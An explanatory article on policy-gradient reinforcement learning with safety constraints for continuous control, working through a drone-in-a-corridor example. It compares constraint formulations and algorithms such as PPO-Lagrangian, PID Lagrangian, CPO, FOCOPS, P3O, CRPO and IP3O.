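# Policy-gradient reinforcement learning for safe control in continuous state and action spaces

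## Policy gradients, continuous spaces and the meanings of "safe"

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the controller so that later trials earn more reward. Policy-gradient methods adjust the controller's parameters directly. They estimate how a small change in each parameter would affect the expected total reward, then move the parameters in the direction that increases it. These methods suit robots, drones and vehicles, whose positions, speeds and motor commands take continuous values.

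Machines of this kind can break themselves or injure people. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a crash counts only as a loss of reward, which enough reward elsewhere can outweigh. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning therefore add a separate safety requirement to the training problem, but their requirements differ. Some limit the average amount of damage, and others limit the probability of any damage. A controller that easily satisfies one definition can fail another in almost every run.

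### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process. At time step t the system has a state sₜ, the controller applies an action aₜ, and the next state comes from a probability distribution that depends only on sₜ and aₜ. In a continuous problem the states and actions are vectors of real numbers, and the transition rule is a probability density p(s′|s,a). Each step also yields a reward r(s,a), and the sum of the rewards along a trajectory is the return. Most algorithms discount the return by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward or a crash penalty 100 steps ahead counts 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

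A policy π is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability distribution over actions. Its parameters θ are usually the weights of a neural network. The common choice for continuous actions is a Gaussian policy, in which the network outputs a mean action and the controller adds normally distributed noise. The noise provides exploration, since an algorithm can only compare actions that the controller has tried. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) used a network with two hidden layers of 64 units to compute the mean.

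One example is small enough to work by hand. Let x be the sideways position of a drone in a corridor, with the centre line at 0 and the walls at −1 and 1. At each step

x′ = x + u + w, with u = −kx + e.

Here u is the action, w is a gust of wind with standard deviation 0.1, and e is exploration noise with standard deviation 0.2. The policy is Gaussian with mean −kx. Its only parameter is the gain k, which sets how hard the drone steers back towards the centre. The safe set, meaning the states in which the system must stay, is |x| ≤ 1.

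### The policy gradient theorem

Training aims to raise J(θ), the expected return. This is difficult because θ affects the return by changing both the actions and, through them, which states the system visits. The effect on the states depends on the dynamics, which the engineer may be unable to write down.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the gradient in five steps, and they carry over to real-valued spaces with integrals in place of sums. Start from the probability density of a whole trajectory τ:

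p(τ) = p(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · p(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · p(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

The expected return is J(θ) = ∫ p(τ) R(τ) dτ, where R(τ) is the return of the trajectory. Differentiate inside the integral, and use the identity ∇p = p ∇log p:

∇J = ∫ p(τ) ∇log p(τ) R(τ) dτ = E[ ∇log p(τ) R(τ) ].

The logarithm turns the long product into a sum. The terms for the initial state and for the transitions do not contain θ, so their derivatives are zero, and only the policy's own terms remain. An action also cannot affect rewards that came before it, so each term needs only Gₜ, the return from step t onwards. Without discounting, the result is

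∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) Gₜ ].

The formula no longer contains the dynamics. They still shape the data, because the system generates the trajectories that the algorithm averages over, but we don't need to know them. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999) proved the theorem in a general form in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, and likewise pointed out that the gradient contains no derivative of the state distribution.

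In the corridor, the derivative of log π with respect to k is −xe/0.2². Suppose the drone is right of centre (x positive), the noise pushes it left (e negative), and the return is good. The derivative is then positive, so the algorithm raises k. This update requires x, e and the rewards, but not the strength of the wind.

Moving the derivative inside the integral needs justification in continuous spaces. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the transition density, policy, reward and initial distribution are continuous and have continuous derivatives. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) allows the reward or cost to jump, which is useful when the cost of a crash goes from 0 to 1 at a wall, but it requires a bound on ∇log π. An ordinary Gaussian policy violates this condition. In the corridor, ∇log π is −xe/0.2², which is unbounded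 because neither x nor e has a limit. Mestres and colleagues restore the bound by cutting off extreme actions and observations, and report that a sufficiently wide cut-off does not affect performance in practice.

### Advantages and critics

Gₜ varies a great deal from one trajectory to the next, which makes the estimated gradient noisy. Subtracting from Gₜ any quantity that depends only on the state leaves the average unchanged, because ∇log π averages to zero over the actions in each state. A well-chosen quantity makes the estimate much less noisy, while a badly chosen one can make it noisier. The natural quantity to subtract is the value V(s), the expected return from state s. Let Q(s,a) be the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The difference

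A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state. Most modern algorithms multiply ∇log π by an estimate of the advantage.

Estimating it usually requires a second network, the critic, alongside the policy network, the actor. These actor-critic methods learn faster, but an inaccurate critic biases the gradient estimate, and even unlimited data would not average out the error. Sutton and colleagues found a condition on the critic's form that removes this bias, but few implementations satisfy it. Mestres and colleagues list the sources of bias in their own experiments, including learned critics and repeated optimisation steps on the same data, but have no tight bounds on the total bias. Many theorems about safe training assume unbiased estimates, so they do not apply to typical implementations.

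### The deterministic policy gradient

A policy can also be deterministic: a = μ(s), with no noise. The formula above then breaks down, because log π has no meaning when all the probability sits on one action. Many researchers believed that a gradient either did not exist in this case or required a model of the dynamics. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved otherwise:

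∇J = E[ ∇μ(s) · ∇ₐQ(s,a) ], with the slope of Q taken at a = μ(s).

This formula applies the chain rule, since the parameters change the action and the action changes Q. It averages the product of the two derivatives over the states that the policy visits. Silver and colleagues also showed that the ordinary policy gradient converges to this expression as the noise shrinks to zero.

The deterministic form can need far fewer samples when actions have many dimensions, because it averages over states only, while the stochastic form averages over states and actions. It also avoids a problem with the stochastic form in the corridor, where individual samples grow without limit as the exploration noise shrinks, even though their average settles down. For a given x, the typical size of a sample −xe/σ² is |x|/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. But the deterministic form depends on the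 critic's slope with respect to the action, and the critic can learn that slope only from actions other than μ(s). Silver and colleagues therefore collected data with a separate, noisy policy.

### Limits on the size of an update: TRPO and PPO

A gradient is accurate only near the current parameters. After a large step the policy visits different states, and the advantages that the algorithm estimated for the old policy no longer describe the new one. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, put a number on the danger. Let L be a surrogate for the expected return: it scores the new policy's actions with the old policy's advantages, at the states that the old policy visited. Then

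J(new) ≥ L(new) − C · max KL, with C = 4γM/(1−γ)².

M is the largest absolute advantage, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action distributions differ in a given state. The maximum runs over all states. An algorithm that always increases the right-hand side never makes the policy worse.

With γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times M, so the penalty would allow only tiny steps. TRPO, the practical algorithm, drops the penalty and maximises L subject to a fixed limit on the divergence. It also replaces the maximum over states with an average over sampled states, because a limit at every state would create too many constraints to handle. The policies within the limit form the trust region. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later showed that the average limit also bounds how much return a step can lose in the worst case.

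The average divergence between two policies can be small even when they differ much more at the positions that matter for safety. Suppose an update in the corridor changes the gain from 0.5 to 0.4. The divergence between the two policies at position x is (0.1x)²/(2 × 0.2²). Averaged over the positions the drone usually occupies, this is about 0.008. At the wall it is 0.125, about fifteen times as much.

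Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the simpler successor that much of the safe-control literature builds on. For each action the controller took, PPO divides the new policy's probability of that action by the old policy's. Once an update has moved this ratio outside a fixed band, usually 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further no longer increases the objective. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues compared this clipping with alternatives on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.8 and 1.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a divergence penalty averaged 0.74. With no clipping or penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task the trained controller did far worse than a random one.

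Clipping only removes the incentive to move the policy further. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that the clipped objective does not define a formal trust region, although other theory supports it. The more important limitation for safety is that both PPO and TRPO restrict how far a policy moves in one update, but not where it ends up. If the reward favours gentle steering, a series of small, permitted updates can lower the gain from 0.5 until the drone constantly hits the walls.

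### What infinite spaces change

An engineer could in principle check every state of a system with a few thousand discrete states. A continuous state space has infinitely many, and a test run visits only a finite number of them. A controller that behaves safely at two neighbouring states might behave unsafely at a state between them, so sampling alone cannot prove that the controller is safe throughout the space.

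With a smoothness assumption, testing finitely many positions can show that a whole interval is safe. The usual assumption is Lipschitz continuity. A function f is L-Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y, so it never changes by more than L per unit of distance. In the corridor without noise and with k = 0.5, the drone's next position is 0.5x, which gives L = 0.5. Suppose we test 21 positions from −1 to 1, spaced 0.1 apart. The worst of them leaves the drone 0.5 from the wall. Any untested position lies within 0.05 of a tested one, so its next position differs by at most 0.025. Every position in the interval therefore leads to a safe next position.

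Two problems limit this argument on real machines. First, the number of test points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A robot arm with six joints has twelve state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and ten values of each give a trillion combinations. Second, the argument requires a known value of L. For a neural network, a provable value is often so large that the grid has to be extremely fine, and contact between a foot and the floor can make the dynamics discontinuous, in which case no L exists.

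### Constrained Markov decision processes

The most common way to add safety is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It has a second signal next to the reward, a cost c(s,a), and a cost limit d. The problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ) ] ≤ d.

A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit. Each cost has the same form as the return, so the policy gradient theorem applies to it too. An algorithm can estimate the gradients of the return and the costs from the same trajectories and combine them, for instance with a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on a cost.

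Papers differ on whether a policy must keep its cost within the limit on average or from every starting state. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) averages the cost over random starting states. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, defines the limit for every starting state. No finite test can confirm this stronger condition in a continuous space, and the CRAX evaluation instead counts a policy as safe if its average cost over 128 episodes is below 25.

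### From average cost to certainty

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common safety requirements and prove how they relate. Numbers from the corridor make the differences concrete. Combining the two equations gives x′ = (1−k)x + e + w. In the long run the variance v of x must reproduce itself, so

v = (1−k)²v + 0.2² + 0.1², and hence v = 0.05 / (1 − (1−k)²).

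For k = 0.5 the standard deviation is 0.26. Each wall is 3.9 standard deviations from the centre, so under a normal distribution about 1 step in 9,000 falls outside the safe set. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

| Gain k | Exploration noise | Standard deviation of x | Unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.26 | about 1 in 9,000 |
| 0.5 | off | 0.12 | about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁷ |
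| 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.44 | about 1 in 44 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.22 | about 1 in 130,000 |

The weakest requirement is the expected-cost constraint of the CMDP. With a cost of 1 for every unsafe step, undiscounted episodes of 1,000 steps, and a limit of 25, as in CRAX, a gain of 0.14 satisfies the constraint. The average cost is about 23, yet the drone reaches a wall in nearly every episode.

An average also doesn't show how much the damage varies between episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a toy problem in which going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right stops both. If damage must never exceed five units, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode does exactly five units of damage. If the limit of five applies only to the average, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. One episode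 in six then does no damage, and more than one in eight does over ten units.

A chance constraint limits the probability that a trajectory ever leaves the safe set: P(some sₜ is unsafe) ≤ δ. With k = 0.5 the drone leaves the safe set in about 10 per cent of 1,000-step episodes, so it meets δ = 0.2 and fails δ = 0.05. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. An expected-cost limit of δ on unsafe steps therefore implies the chance constraint, and *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) builds a training method on a replacement of this kind. The bound becomes loose over long runs. In 10,000 steps the drone makes 1.07 unsafe steps on average, which is useless as a bound on a probability because it exceeds 1, while the true probability of leaving is about 65 per cent.

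Rare failures also make the cost gradient hard to estimate. If 1 step in 9,000 is unsafe, about four in five batches of 2,000 steps contain no failure. In those batches, the sampled cost is zero at every step, and its estimated gradient is zero too.

A state-wise constraint applies to each time step separately instead of to a total. The form that matters most for control requires the state to be safe at every step of every trajectory. Wachi and colleagues also describe a milder form, which limits only the expected cost at each step. An almost-sure constraint must hold with probability one, and it can apply either to each step or to a total, as in the five-unit example. Tracking the remaining budget turns any almost-sure limit on a total into a state-wise one, because the total stays within the limit exactly when no single step costs more than what is left. When the requirement is to remain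 in the safe set, "at every step of every trajectory" and "almost surely" differ only by events of probability zero, and both imply the chance constraint for every δ.

No gain achieves almost-sure safety in the corridor over an unlimited run. With k = 0.5, wherever the drone is, the next step takes it out of the safe set with probability at least 1 in 130,000, because normally distributed noise has no largest value. The chance of staying in the safe set for n steps therefore shrinks to zero as n grows. Switching off the exploration noise delays failure enormously but does not prevent it, since the wind is Gaussian too. If e and w together could never exceed 0.5 in size, then from any |x| ≤ 1 the next position would satisfy |x′| ≤ 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the corridor would be an invariant set, one that the system never leaves once inside. Whether almost-sure safety is possible thus depends on the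 assumed disturbance, even before an algorithm is chosen. Wachi and colleagues note that policies under almost-sure constraints usually earn less reward than policies under looser ones.

### Stability

Control engineers often prove stability, which is easy to mistake for safety. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it and converge to it. Without noise, the drone in the corridor follows x′ = (1−k)x, and its equilibrium x = 0 is asymptotically stable for every k between 0 and 2.

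A gain of 0.14 is therefore stable, but with noise it still produces an unsafe position about once in 44 steps. At k = 2, the noise-free drone alternates between x and −x forever, so it never converges, but it also never leaves the corridor if it starts inside. A stability proof helps with safety only if it also shows how far the system can stray on the way to equilibrium.

### During training and after it

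Every requirement above can apply to the finished controller alone or to every controller the algorithm tries during training. An untrained drone might start with k = −0.1, which steers it away from the centre at an ever-increasing rate. This is harmless in a simulator but would wreck a real drone. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites planetary exploration and healthcare as applications where constraints have to hold almost surely even during learning. Wachi and colleagues find that algorithms for total-cost constraints are usually designed for safety after convergence, while those for constraints on single steps are usually designed for safety during training too. In their table, several well-known algorithms, including PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, have no theoretical guarantee of either kind.

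The deployed controller may also differ from the last one in training, because engineers often switch off the exploration noise. Montenegro and colleagues call this deterministic deployment and justify it on grounds of reliability, safety and traceability. It helps a great deal in the corridor, as the first two rows of the table show, but it can do harm elsewhere. In the left-or-right problem with an average limit of five units, the policy meets its limit only because it is random. If the controller always takes the likelier action instead, it goes left forever and the damage grows without limit.

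## Safety as a limit on expected cost

The expected-cost constraint of a CMDP is the weakest of the common safety requirements, but researchers use it more than any other because it takes little engineering work. The training algorithm requires a cost signal alongside the reward, but no equations for the dynamics or special form of policy. The approach also scales to large problems. *Constrained Policy Optimization* applied it to a simulated humanoid with 102 state variables.

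With a cost limit, the designer also doesn't have to tune a penalty by hand. Penalty methods subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, and the right multiple is hard to find. The same paper tested such penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost outside a region narrower than the circle. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the trained robot incurred massive costs. With a penalty of 5, it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward.

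A limit such as 25 unsafe steps per episode, by contrast, has a clear meaning before training starts. According to Packt Hub, OpenAI argued that constraints let designers pick outcomes and leave the trade-offs to the algorithm. It made this argument when it released *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robots that must reach goals among hazards. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration.

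### The Lagrangian method

The standard algorithm attaches a Lagrange multiplier λ to the cost. Write J(θ) for the expected return, J_C(θ) for the expected total cost and d for the limit. The Lagrangian is

L(θ, λ) = J(θ) − λ (J_C(θ) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Researchers call this a primal-dual method because the algorithm changes the primal variable θ to raise L and the dual variable λ to lower it.

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their total costs to estimate J_C.
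2. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + K_I (J_C − d)), where K_I is a step size.
3. Estimate two advantages for every action in the batch, A for the reward and A_C for the cost.
4. Update the policy with the combined advantage A − λA_C in place of A.

PPO-Lagrangian uses PPO for the last step. Suppose an action has a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 1. At λ = 1 the combined advantage is 2, so the update makes the action more likely. At λ = 5 it is −2, so the update makes it less likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation, which rises while the policy is over budget and can fall once it is under.

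*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) trains separate critics for reward and cost, because a single critic for the combined signal would be out of date whenever λ changed quickly. It also divides the policy gradient by 1 + λ. Without this division, λ = 99 would make the cost part of the gradient 99 times its normal size, and the resulting step could wreck the policy.

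### Why the cost oscillates

The method can break the limit many times during training even if the final policy meets it. An idealised run shows why. The limit is 25, and we assume that pursuing reward raises the average cost by 10 per policy update while each unit of λ lowers it by 10, so the cost stays constant when λ = 1. The run uses K_I = 0.1 and starts with a cost of 25 and no penalty. The second and third columns of the table follow the four steps above, and the last two add a correction that the next subsection explains.

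| Round | Cost | λ | Cost, corrected | λ, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 1 | 35 | 1 | 35 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 35 | 2 | 30 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 25 | 2 | 22.5 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 15 | 1 | 21.3 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 24.4 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 25 | 0 | 26.6 | 1.05 |
| 7 | 35 | 1 | 26.1 | 1.13 |

In round 1 the multiplier λ reaches its correct value, but the cost is already 10 over the limit, so λ keeps rising. By round 3 the cost is back at the limit and λ is twice its correct value, so the next update lowers the cost to 15. The multiplier then falls to zero, the updates optimize only the reward, and the cycle starts again. The average cost over the six rounds of a cycle is exactly 25, although a third of the policies exceed the limit.

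Stooke and colleagues recognised this behaviour from control engineering. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, so it acts as an integral controller, which responds only to accumulated error. Its output lags behind the error, by up to a quarter of a cycle when the updates are small, and they found this lag in the training curves of a simulated robot.

Real problems have some damping, which the example leaves out. In continuous time, with f as the quantity to minimise, g as the constraint violation and α as the multiplier's learning rate, the parameters x obey

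ẍ + A ẋ + α g ∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ ∇²g.

This is the equation of a mass on a spring, with A acting as friction. A comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. In the example both are linear, so A is zero and the oscillations never die down. If A is positive definite, the system converges to a solution that satisfies the constraint, but A is not guaranteed to be positive definite on the loss surface of a neural network.

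Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) point out in *SGPC* that a learned critic trained mostly on data from outside the safe region may be unreliable once the policy enters that region. As a remedy, their algorithm samples nearby actions when the cost critic predicts that an action breaks the limit, and moves the policy towards one with a lower predicted cost. This correction stops once the critic predicts that the policy is safe, so it depends on the same critic.

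Updating the multiplier faster doesn't fully solve the problem either. For a fixed policy, L is linear in λ, so the λ that minimises it is zero if the cost is under the limit and the maximum allowed value if the cost is over. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this response "bang-bang" and avoid it by using a different objective, for which they find the best multiplier by numerical search. When Stooke and colleagues used ordinary updates with K_I = 0.1 on a hard Safety Gym task, the cost stayed under control, but the multiplier similarly jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

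### PID control of the multiplier

Engineers usually fix an oscillating integral controller by adding two terms. A PID controller responds to the current error (proportional), the sum of past errors (integral) and the rate of change (derivative). Stooke and colleagues applied the same rule to the multiplier:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Here Δ = J_C − d is the current violation. I is the running sum of Δ, which the algorithm keeps at or above zero. The last term, ∂, is the increase in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method.

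The corrected columns of the table use K_P = 0.05 and no derivative term. In round 1 the proportional term adds 0.5 to λ, so the cost starts to fall a round earlier. The extra penalty shrinks with the violation, and by round 7 the cost is within about 1 of the limit. In the equation of motion, the proportional term adds a multiple of ∇g∇gᵀ to A. This matrix is positive semidefinite, so it can only add friction.

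The derivative term can act before any violation occurs. In round 6 of the plain run, the cost has just jumped from 15 to 25 and the multiplier λ is still zero. With K_D = 0.05, λ would be 0.5, and the cost would next rise by 5 instead of 10. The integral term is still needed because the other two terms vanish when the cost settles at the limit, and without a lasting penalty, maximizing the reward would raise the cost again.

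On Safety Gym, Stooke and colleagues varied the integral gain K_I over several orders of magnitude. On one four-legged robot task, proportional control removed most of the oscillation for K_I above 10⁻⁴, and returns stayed fairly high below 10⁻¹. Over most of that range, proportional control also reduced total violation during training on all four tasks compared. When they scaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, multiplying the rewards by 10 or 0.1 barely changed the learning curves. Without this scaling, the designer would need to retune the controller for every new reward.

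Later evidence for PID control is less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022), which builds the remaining cost budget into the state, reports no significant difference between a PID multiplier and an ordinary one after considerable tuning. On a simulated car task, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the 99th percentile was higher with PID, 83 against 64. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID control with several constraints at once, where a change in one multiplier shifts the policy and disturbs the other costs. The costs followed their limits steadily only in a narrow range of settings, around K_I = 10⁻³. PID control seems to make one constraint easier to manage, but the designer still has to tune the gains.

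*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate regulator from control theory, which estimates all the disturbances acting on the cost and compensates for them. The plain and PID updates are special cases of it. All the reported tests are in simulation.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, doesn't carry a multiplier over from one round to the next. It treats every policy update as a small constrained problem of its own. CPO starts from TRPO's trust region and adds the cost limit:

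maximise E[A(s,a)]
subject to J_C(old) + E[A_C(s,a)] / (1−γ) ≤ d and average KL ≤ δ.

As in TRPO, both averages use the old policy's states and the new policy's actions. The second term of the constraint estimates how much the update will change the total cost. The algorithm can compute this estimate from trajectories it already has, without first running the new policy.

A neural network makes even this problem too hard to solve exactly. CPO replaces the objective and the cost with straight lines and the KL divergence with a quadratic. Let Δθ be the change in the parameters, g and b the gradients of reward and cost, c = J_C(old) − d the current violation, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. The problem becomes

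maximise gᵀΔθ subject to c + bᵀΔθ ≤ 0 and ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ δ.

Its solution is Δθ = H⁻¹(g − νb)/μ. The multipliers ν and μ apply only to this update, and with a single constraint a formula gives both. H has one row per network parameter, so CPO approximates products with H⁻¹ iteratively. A line search then shortens the step if it violates the sampled constraints.

The corridor has a single parameter, the gain k. Suppose the reward favours gentle steering, the limit is 25 unsafe steps per 1,000, and k is currently 0.2, at which about 7 steps in 1,000 are unsafe. With δ = 0.01, the trust region allows k to fall by 0.076, to 0.124. The linearised cost at that point is 17, which is within the limit, but the true cost curve bends upwards and about 31 steps in 1,000 are unsafe. A line search on the old policy's data may catch some of this error before the update. If it catches none, the next update can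 still correct the violation, because the linearised constraint then requires k to rise by only about 0.01, well inside the trust region.

Sometimes no step inside the trust region satisfies the linearised constraint. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a recovery step,

Δθ = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) · H⁻¹b,

which goes as far as the trust region allows in the direction that lowers the cost fastest.

The paper compared CPO with a primal-dual method that had the same trust region. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit on every task, while the primal-dual method often over- or under-corrected. In one run, the primal-dual method kept the four-legged robot's cost near the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations on the simplest robot but substantially reduced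 its reward.

In most of these tests, CPO constrained the real cost plus the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, as predicted by a model it learned during training. This added safety margin almost completely offset the approximation errors. Stooke and colleagues, two of whom had worked on CPO, later cited a comparison on Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better.

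### What CPO's bound is worth

CPO became known for its guarantee as much as for its results. If the new policy solves the constrained problem exactly, before any linearisation, then

J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1−γ)².

The quantity ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage, computed with the old policy's A_C.

A general result on the difference between two policies shows that J_C(new) exceeds the estimate in the constraint by at most 2γε/(1−γ)² times the average total variation distance, another measure of how much the action distributions differ. Pinsker's inequality bounds this average distance by √(δ/2). Since the constraint keeps the estimate at or below d, J_C(new) is at most d + √(2δ)γε/(1−γ)².

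With ordinary values of γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, √(2δ) is 0.141 and 1/(1−γ)² is 10,000, so the slack is 0.141 × 0.99 × 10,000, or about 1,400. If an unsafe step costs 1, a policy that is unsafe at every step has a discounted cost of 1/(1−γ) = 100. The theorem's upper bound of d + 1,400 therefore rules out no policy, since none can have a cost above 100.

To bring the slack down to 1 with ε = 1, δ would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹, two million times smaller. ε also shrinks as the two policies get closer, so for small updates the bound tightens faster than it would with ε fixed. But ε is a maximum over all states, and in a continuous space no sample of trajectories can measure it. The paper also describes an update that replaces the trust region with a penalty on divergence and guarantees both constraint satisfaction and non-decreasing reward, but according to the paper its steps would be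 too small for practical use. CPO's cost stays near the limit in experiments because the estimates are usually accurate for small steps.

The bound also leaves out the errors that the practical algorithm adds. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, list three sources: sampling, the Taylor approximations and the approximate inverse of H. Together, these errors often produce updates that break the constraint and need recovery steps, which waste data.

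### Simpler updates

Zhang and colleagues' own algorithm, FOCOPS, removes the last two errors by solving the problem in two stages. The first stage ignores the network and asks which action distribution would be best in each state. The answer has a nearly closed form:

π*(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) · exp( (A(s,a) − λA_C(s,a)) / T ).

T is a temperature that controls how far the new distribution departs from the old one. For example, if T = 1 and an action's reward and cost advantages are both 1, its probability before normalisation is multiplied by 2.7 at λ = 0 and by 0.37 at λ = 2. The second stage uses ordinary gradient steps to bring the network close to π*, and skips states where the policy has already moved too far.

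In practice, FOCOPS keeps T fixed and adjusts λ with the Lagrangian rule, so the multiplier can still cause problems by adjusting too late. CPO's worst-case bound applies to π* and is just as loose there. It holds only approximately for the network that imitates π*.

P3O uses a penalty instead of a multiplier. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add to PPO's loss the term

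κ · max(0, estimated cost − limit),

with the same clipping on the cost as on the reward. A one-variable problem shows why the maximum with zero matters. Maximise 2x subject to x ≤ 1. The answer is x = 1, and the Lagrange multiplier is 2, because each extra unit of limit would be worth 2 units of reward.

Suppose the reward is 2x and the cost x must not exceed 1. With a fixed penalty κx on all cost, the objective is (2 − κ)x. Maximising it makes x grow without bound in the positive direction for κ = 1 and in the negative direction for κ = 5, which resembles the failure of the four-legged robot under fixed penalties. A squared penalty κ(x − 1)² on the excess gives x = 1 + 1/κ, which always exceeds the limit. But with the penalty κ · max(0, x − 1), any κ above 2 gives exactly x = 1. Zhang, Shen and colleagues proved more generally that the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained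 one if κ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier.

The designer doesn't know that multiplier in advance, and can't choose a huge κ because the loss uses states from the old policy. The worst-case error from doing so grows in proportion to κ and to the square root of the divergence between the old and new policies. P3O therefore rescales the advantages to a standard range, after which one fixed κ worked well across the tested tasks. The algorithm can also start from an unsafe policy, since the penalty pushes the policy back towards the limit.

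In each round, CRPO estimates every cost. If all are within their limits plus a small tolerance, it takes a step that raises the reward. Otherwise, it picks one violated constraint and takes a step that lowers that cost, ignoring the reward. CRPO uses no penalty factor or multiplier, and any policy-gradient method can supply the steps.

Under certain assumptions, the multiplier form has the same best value as the constrained problem, a property called zero duality gap. But Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, object that in primal-dual methods a large multiplier takes time to come down after the policy has become safe, as it does after round 3 in the table. They designed CRPO to avoid this delay by switching to improving reward as soon as the policy is safe.

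If each step changed the cost by 10 and the tolerance were zero, the cost in that example would alternate between 25 and 35. Half the policies tried in training would break the limit, but the algorithm returns a policy chosen at random from those at which it took a reward step, which here all have a cost of 25.

Xu and colleagues proved that, with natural policy gradient steps, the shortfall in reward and the constraint violation both shrink in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, up to errors from the function approximation. In the best earlier result for a primal-dual method in large state spaces, the violation shrank in proportion to 1/T^(1/4). Cutting the violation tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds at the first rate and 10,000 times as many at the second.

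A year earlier, Yu, Yang and colleagues had also addressed the constrained problem directly in *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They objected that every value of λ defines a new reinforcement learning problem, which in theory the algorithm must solve to optimality before λ changes. They replace both reward and cost with simple quadratic functions and average these over successive rounds, which smooths out the sampling noise. If the quadratic problem has no solution, they relax the limit by the smallest possible amount. The policies converge to a stationary point, where no small change helps, though a better policy may exist elsewhere.

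### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods keep the expected-cost framework or its machinery and try to improve what happens near the limit. P3O's penalty has no effect until the cost exceeds the limit and then switches on at full strength. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, blame such abrupt changes for unstable training. Their algorithm, IP3O, replaces max(0, x) with a smooth function of the excess x:

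x if x ≥ 0, and α(exp(x/α) − 1) if x < 0.

The function is negative below the limit, so the policy gets a bonus for being safe. With α = 1, the slope is 1 at the limit, 0.9 slightly below it at x = −0.1, and 0.05 far below it at x = −3. The function therefore pushes the policy away from the limit before the policy reaches it, but adds almost no further bonus for excessive caution.

In the one-variable problem with a penalty factor of 4 and α = 1, the bonus lowers the best x from 1 to 0.31, so the policy keeps a safety margin but gives up about two thirds of the available reward. Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solution whenever the penalty factor is at least as large as the Lagrange multiplier. The example meets that condition, with a factor of 4 and a multiplier of 2, but the solutions differ, so the equivalence cannot hold in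 general. A second theorem in the paper does allow for an error that grows with α.

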